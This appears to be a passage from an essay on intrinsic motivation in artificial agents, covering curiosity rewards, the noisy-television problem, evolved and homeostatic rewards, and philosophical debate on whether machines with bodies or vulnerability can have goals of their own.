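2. One network looks at two successive lists and guesses which action the program took in between. Training this network keeps information about things the program can affect and tends to discard the rest.
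3. Another network predicts the next list from the current list and the chosen action.
4. The error in that prediction is the reward.

With no reward from the game, the program learned to get through more than 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Yuri Burda and colleagues tried the idea in 54 environments in 2018, again without using the score. The score still rose in many of the games. Dying usually sends a player back to the start, which the program could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. Pong was an exception, because the program learned to prolong the rallies instead of winning them.

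These results depend on the games' designers, who put new scenery behind each obstacle to keep human players interested. A program that looks for novelty will therefore usually make progress too. Tasks such as completing a tax return are not designed this way.

### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error has a well-known flaw called the *noisy-television problem*. Suppose a robot exploring a house comes across a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next pattern of dots, so the error never falls, and the robot can keep collecting reward by watching forever.

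Pathak's program could ignore static that it couldn't affect. Burda and colleagues therefore put a television in a simulated maze and gave the program a button that changed the channel at random. The picture now depended partly on the program's actions, and the program's learning slowed drastically.

Schmidhuber had already proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward improvement in the predictions instead of error. Suppose the robot keeps a record of its average error for each thing it could attend to:

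| Object | Error a minute ago | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare wall | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Television static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New toy | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A robot that seeks out whatever it predicts badly will keep watching television static, because static is random and never becomes predictable. If it seeks improvement in its predictions instead, it will play with a toy until it has nothing more to learn from it.

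Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner tested curiosity as a source of motivation in 2007 with a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The dog could turn its head, bite and hit, and it had one toy suited to biting and another to hitting. It began by moving at random, then went through a stage of trying the same action on everything, and eventually bit the first toy and hit the second. The researchers didn't program that order, but they chose the actions and sensors and wrote the rule for measuring the dog's progress in learning.

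Measuring progress is harder than measuring error, because the robot needs enough experience of each activity to detect a trend. It may also give up on a difficult activity just before it would have started to improve. Later in 2018, Burda and other colleagues instead built a program that learned to predict the output of a second network, whose random weights never changed, when both were given the same picture. There is always a right answer to learn, so the error measures how unfamiliar the picture is. With this error added as a reward to the game's own score, the program averaged 8,152 points at Montezuma's Revenge, compared with about 4,750 for an average human player. The program might still be drawn to a screen of static that never repeated.

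A program that seeks learning progress would eventually lose interest in chess, as Hofstadter's imaginary program did, but it might turn to memorizing a telephone directory rather than to poetry. Memorizing a directory also brings steady progress, and there are always more numbers to learn. People find most directories dull because they have no use for the contents, but a reward for learning alone doesn't distinguish useful from useless knowledge.

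### Curiosity in language models

Reinforcement learning can make a language model settle too early on a few ways of answering. Runpeng Dai and colleagues introduced a curiosity bonus in 2025 to counter this. The bonus is larger when an answer had a low probability under the model, and when several estimates of the answer's value disagree. Their method scored about three points higher than standard training on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

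Another system from 2025, Absolute Zero, comes closer to rewarding what is learnable. Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model invent programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer checked the answers by running the code. The model earned more for inventing a puzzle that it rarely solved, such as 0.75 for one that it solved on a quarter of its attempts. It earned nothing for a puzzle that it always solved, or for one that it never solved, the equivalent of television static.

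The model's curiosity works within a domain that people defined. The researchers didn't have to write any of the puzzles, but they chose three kinds of puzzle and provided the means of checking them, and the model had already learned to program from text and code written by people.

### Rewards that evolve

Somebody also had to decide to reward these programs for learning. In animals, a preference for learning presumably evolved because those that explored tended to leave more descendants. But natural selection gives an individual almost no guidance during its life. *Learning and evolution*, a paper on combining the two processes, points out that what an animal senses indicates only very indirectly how well it is doing. Evolution may be able to turn this sensory information into reward signals that the animal generates itself.

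In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures living on a grid with plants to eat and carnivores to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One scored the creature's current situation and stayed the same throughout its life. The other chose its actions and could learn. If an action raised the score, the creature became more likely to repeat it.

Nobody scored the creatures or specified what they should find rewarding. Creatures that starved or met a carnivore died. Those with enough energy reproduced, passing on their inherited networks with some mutations, but not what they had learned. A creature that happened to inherit a liking for plants would learn to approach them, and was more likely to have offspring.

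Populations that could both learn and evolve generally lasted longest, and those that could only learn did better than those that could only evolve. In one population that survived for a very long time, selection first preserved the genes for liking plants. Later it preserved genes that made creatures approach plants from birth, and the genes for liking plants began to drift. An inherited preference was most useful while the creatures still had to learn how to satisfy it.

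Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would be best for a learner to inherit. They distinguished reward from *fitness*, which measures how successful a whole life has been. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't itself add to fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty.

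They tried 3,240 ways of rewarding the animal. The best was this:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

If a hungry animal gets more reward when it isn't thirsty, it learns to drink. Many rewards of this kind led to more eating than any reward based on hunger alone. But animals that got too much reward for avoiding thirst drank enough and ate too little.

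In a second experiment, the food was in closed boxes, and an animal had to open one and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 rewards made opening a box less unpleasant than the animal's usual hungry state. The animal therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes, which looks like play, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

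The kitchen lost its value to the robot when the charger was gone, but these animals kept opening boxes that had never held any food. So a means can become an end over generations. This helps explain Allport's functional autonomy, but not how one child comes to love chess within a few years.

Singh and colleagues tested every reward on a list they had drawn up, rather than simulating evolution, and picked the winner using a measure of fitness they had written. Ackley and Littman specified less, since selection happened through death and reproduction, but they still decided that plants gave energy and that creatures without energy died.

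### Reward from bodily balance

Living bodies work only within narrow limits on conditions such as temperature, salt and water. *Homeostasis* is the process of staying within those limits. Simon's programmed drives interrupted other activities when a need became urgent, but his account didn't explain how an animal learns what will satisfy that need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) connects need with learning by defining reward as progress toward a healthy state.

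They measure an animal's drive by its distance from a *setpoint*, the ideal level of whatever the body regulates. The reward for eating is the amount by which the drive falls:

reward = drive before − drive after

For a single need, suppose the drive is the square of the distance. An animal that is four units short of food has a drive of 16. If it eats three units, it is one short and the drive is 1, so the reward is 15. The same meal has a different value in other states:

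| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after three units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1 | +15 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 0 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

Nobody has to write separate rules for enjoying food when hungry and refusing it when full.

The animal would not gain by starving itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. Going from a deficit of 0 to 4 gives it a reward of −16, and returning to 0 gives it +16, so without discounting the total is zero. If a reward one step later counts for only 90% as much, the return counts for 14.4 and the total is −1.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that, with discounting, the behavior that maximizes reward also keeps the body closest to its setpoint over time.

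Keramati and Gutkin write that "one does not play chess" on an empty stomach, and in their full formula a large need can outweigh a smaller one. The formula raises the distance for each need to a power, adds the results and takes a root of the total. With fourth powers and a square root, an animal that is two units short of food and lacks nothing else gets a reward of 4 for eating two units. If it is also four units short of water, the reward for the same meal is only about 0.5, because thirst now accounts for nearly all of its drive.

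The theory also covers how animals learn to prepare for a bodily change before it happens. In one experiment, animals heard or saw a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowered their body temperature. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animal learned to do the same, because warming up early reduced its total distance from the setpoint.

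In animals, however, reward depends on more than a fall in need. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for water that went straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate how well something will meet a need. That would explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no nutritional value.

A designer who uses this model doesn't have to reward each useful action, but still has to choose the needs, the setpoints and the powers in the formula. Keramati and Gutkin leave those choices to evolution. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) report in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* that simulated agents have learned to move their whole bodies as a by-product of having to find food, and that the method has worked on a real robot. They consider curiosity a useful addition because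 an animal that has found water may have to leave it to look for food.

### Elephants and soda cans

These simulated animals have bodies only in the sense that a program keeps track of some numbers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that AI should begin with real bodies. In his 1990 paper "Elephants Don't Play Chess", he argued that it would be unfair to say elephants have no intelligence worth studying just because they don't play chess. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, older research pursued isolated high-level skills in microworlds, while Brooks's approach pursued coordinated low-level skills in the unrestricted world.

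Brooks pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and find food, whereas writing is only about 5,000 years old. He concluded that moving and surviving are the hard part. The time evolution took is at best a rough guide to difficulty, because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to play chess. But his conclusion fits how much better language models are at mathematics than at operating a simulated humanoid.

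Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans. It had no map or overall plan. Its simple behaviors triggered one another through their effects on the world. For example, the hand closed when something came between its fingers. Herbert could cope with a moved chair that would have defeated a program relying on an out-of-date map. But engineers had written each behavior, and Herbert had no need for cans. A machine with a body has to deal with the world, but the body alone does not give it a motive for doing so.

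Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that a person's purposes and bodily needs make some facts stand out and leave others in the background. The weight of the pieces never matters in a game of chess, for example, but it may matter to someone manufacturing chess sets. He thought a computer has to check each fact against a table of objectives.

He also thought that people discover their needs by satisfying them. Someone feels restless without knowing why, tries various things and finds that one of them helps. A man who falls in love didn't need that particular woman beforehand, but afterwards he does, and he feels that he had lacked her all along.

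A homeostatic program can do part of this, since it has to learn by trial and error that food reduces its drive. Dreyfus himself says that people build up skills by moving at random until something satisfies a need and then following the principle "Do that again", which is close to a description of reinforcement learning. The lover is a harder case, because Keramati and Gutkin's animal can discover new ways to reach its setpoints but can't acquire a new setpoint.

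Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why people couldn't build an artificial agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he objected to doing it with a digital computer.

### Whether anything is at stake

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a deeper reason for thinking that bodies matter. He argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism exists only by continually replacing the material it is made of. Unlike a stone, an animal must keep breathing and eating to go on existing, so things can be good or bad for it. A guided torpedo can hit or miss its target, but neither outcome matters to it.

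The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure makes a difference to the system itself.
2. It makes such a difference only if the system has to act in order to go on existing.
3. Organisms have to do this, and present-day machines don't.
4. So organisms have goals of their own, and present-day machines have only their designers' goals.

In 2000 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo evolved a simulated robot that approached lights and kept the activity of its artificial neurons within set limits. If the activity went outside those limits, the connections between neurons changed. When he swapped the robot's left and right light sensors, it turned away from the light at first, but in many cases it eventually recovered. In 2003 he nevertheless argued that robots like this had no concerns of their own, because their existence didn't depend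 on success. He suggested that habits might play the role that metabolism plays in living things. A habit survives only if the agent keeps repeating it, so an agent might come to have a way of life to preserve. This would explain better than hunger does why the child goes on playing chess after the grandfather's death.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) complain that people often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" They propose building robots from soft materials that can tear, with sensors to detect the damage. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their prediction that such a robot's basic values "would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed." This prediction goes too far, because the designers would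 still choose the materials and what the sensors detect, though they might not have to list every danger.

Defenders of simulated needs can reply that a number in a program can play the same causal role as hunger, just as the thirsty robot's number did for thirst. If a patient's hunger signals failed and surgeons implanted a chip that sent the right ones, the patient would still want lunch.

Defenders of Jonas can reply that the patient's need for lunch is real, so the example shows that a signal of need can be artificial, not that the need itself can be. When a simulated animal starves, the computer runs as well as before, and a researcher can restore the animal from a saved copy.

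This answer is strong against simulations but weaker against machines in general, because a robot that had to find power before its only memory faded would be at real risk. Being restorable doesn't remove all risk either. Tardigrades, animals up to about a millimeter long, can dry out, stop nearly all their chemical activity and revive years later, yet drought can still harm them.

The second step of the argument is the most doubtful. A hunger striker puts a cause ahead of staying alive, and the cause is surely the striker's own. Jonas could say that only a creature for which survival once mattered could come to care about anything else. That may be how caring arose on Earth, but it doesn't follow that caring can arise only that way. Bacteria are also a problem for the argument, because they maintain themselves. Either they care in some minimal sense, which makes caring very different from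 what Haugeland had in mind, or maintaining oneself isn't enough for caring.

### What an experiment could decide

Some of the claims about vulnerability can be tested. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) built a neural network that recognized handwritten digits, and the digits it recognized affected its ability to learn. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network classified a digit, compared a simulated version of itself that accepted the digit's effect with one that rejected it, and kept the version that did better on recent examples. If it misread the digit, it could make the wrong change.

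The researchers then kept swapping the labels, so the network might have to call every 0 a "nine". An ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one when there were no swaps. When the researchers swapped labels about every hundred digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network having its own "skin in the game". A simpler explanation is that it could adjust its learning rate and the ordinary network couldn't. They also tested a network whose rate drifted randomly, but not one that tried higher and lower rates safely and kept the better one. If such a network did equally well, the benefit would come from adjustment, not from vulnerability. The network's concern for accuracy also came from a line of code the researchers wrote,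 which made it select the more accurate version.

Robots would allow a better test of Man and Damasio's claim that vulnerability improves intelligence. Engineers could build two robots with the same controller. Overheating would damage the memory of one, while the other would only record simulated damage as a number. As long as that number matched the real damage, the robots should behave alike. They might behave differently when heat had an effect the engineers hadn't simulated, such as distorting a sensor. If the robot at real risk then learned to handle new dangers better than the other, that would support the claim.

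Existing AI systems provide evidence that skill doesn't require vulnerability. AlphaZero mastered chess even though losing couldn't harm it, and language models complete a good deal of freelance work without having to feed themselves. Language models are the less clear-cut example, because they learned from text written by people who did have to feed themselves.

No comparison of behavior could establish whether the outcome matters to the robot. *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) reports experiments in which networks of living nerve cells and artificial networks responded to stimulation in the same two ways. They learned actions that stopped the stimulation, and when no action could stop it, they weakened the connections from the cells that received it. Someone who thinks that caring consists in what a system does will count this as evidence that the two kinds of network are alike in this respect.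 Jonas would say that only the living cells had something to lose, whatever the experiments showed.
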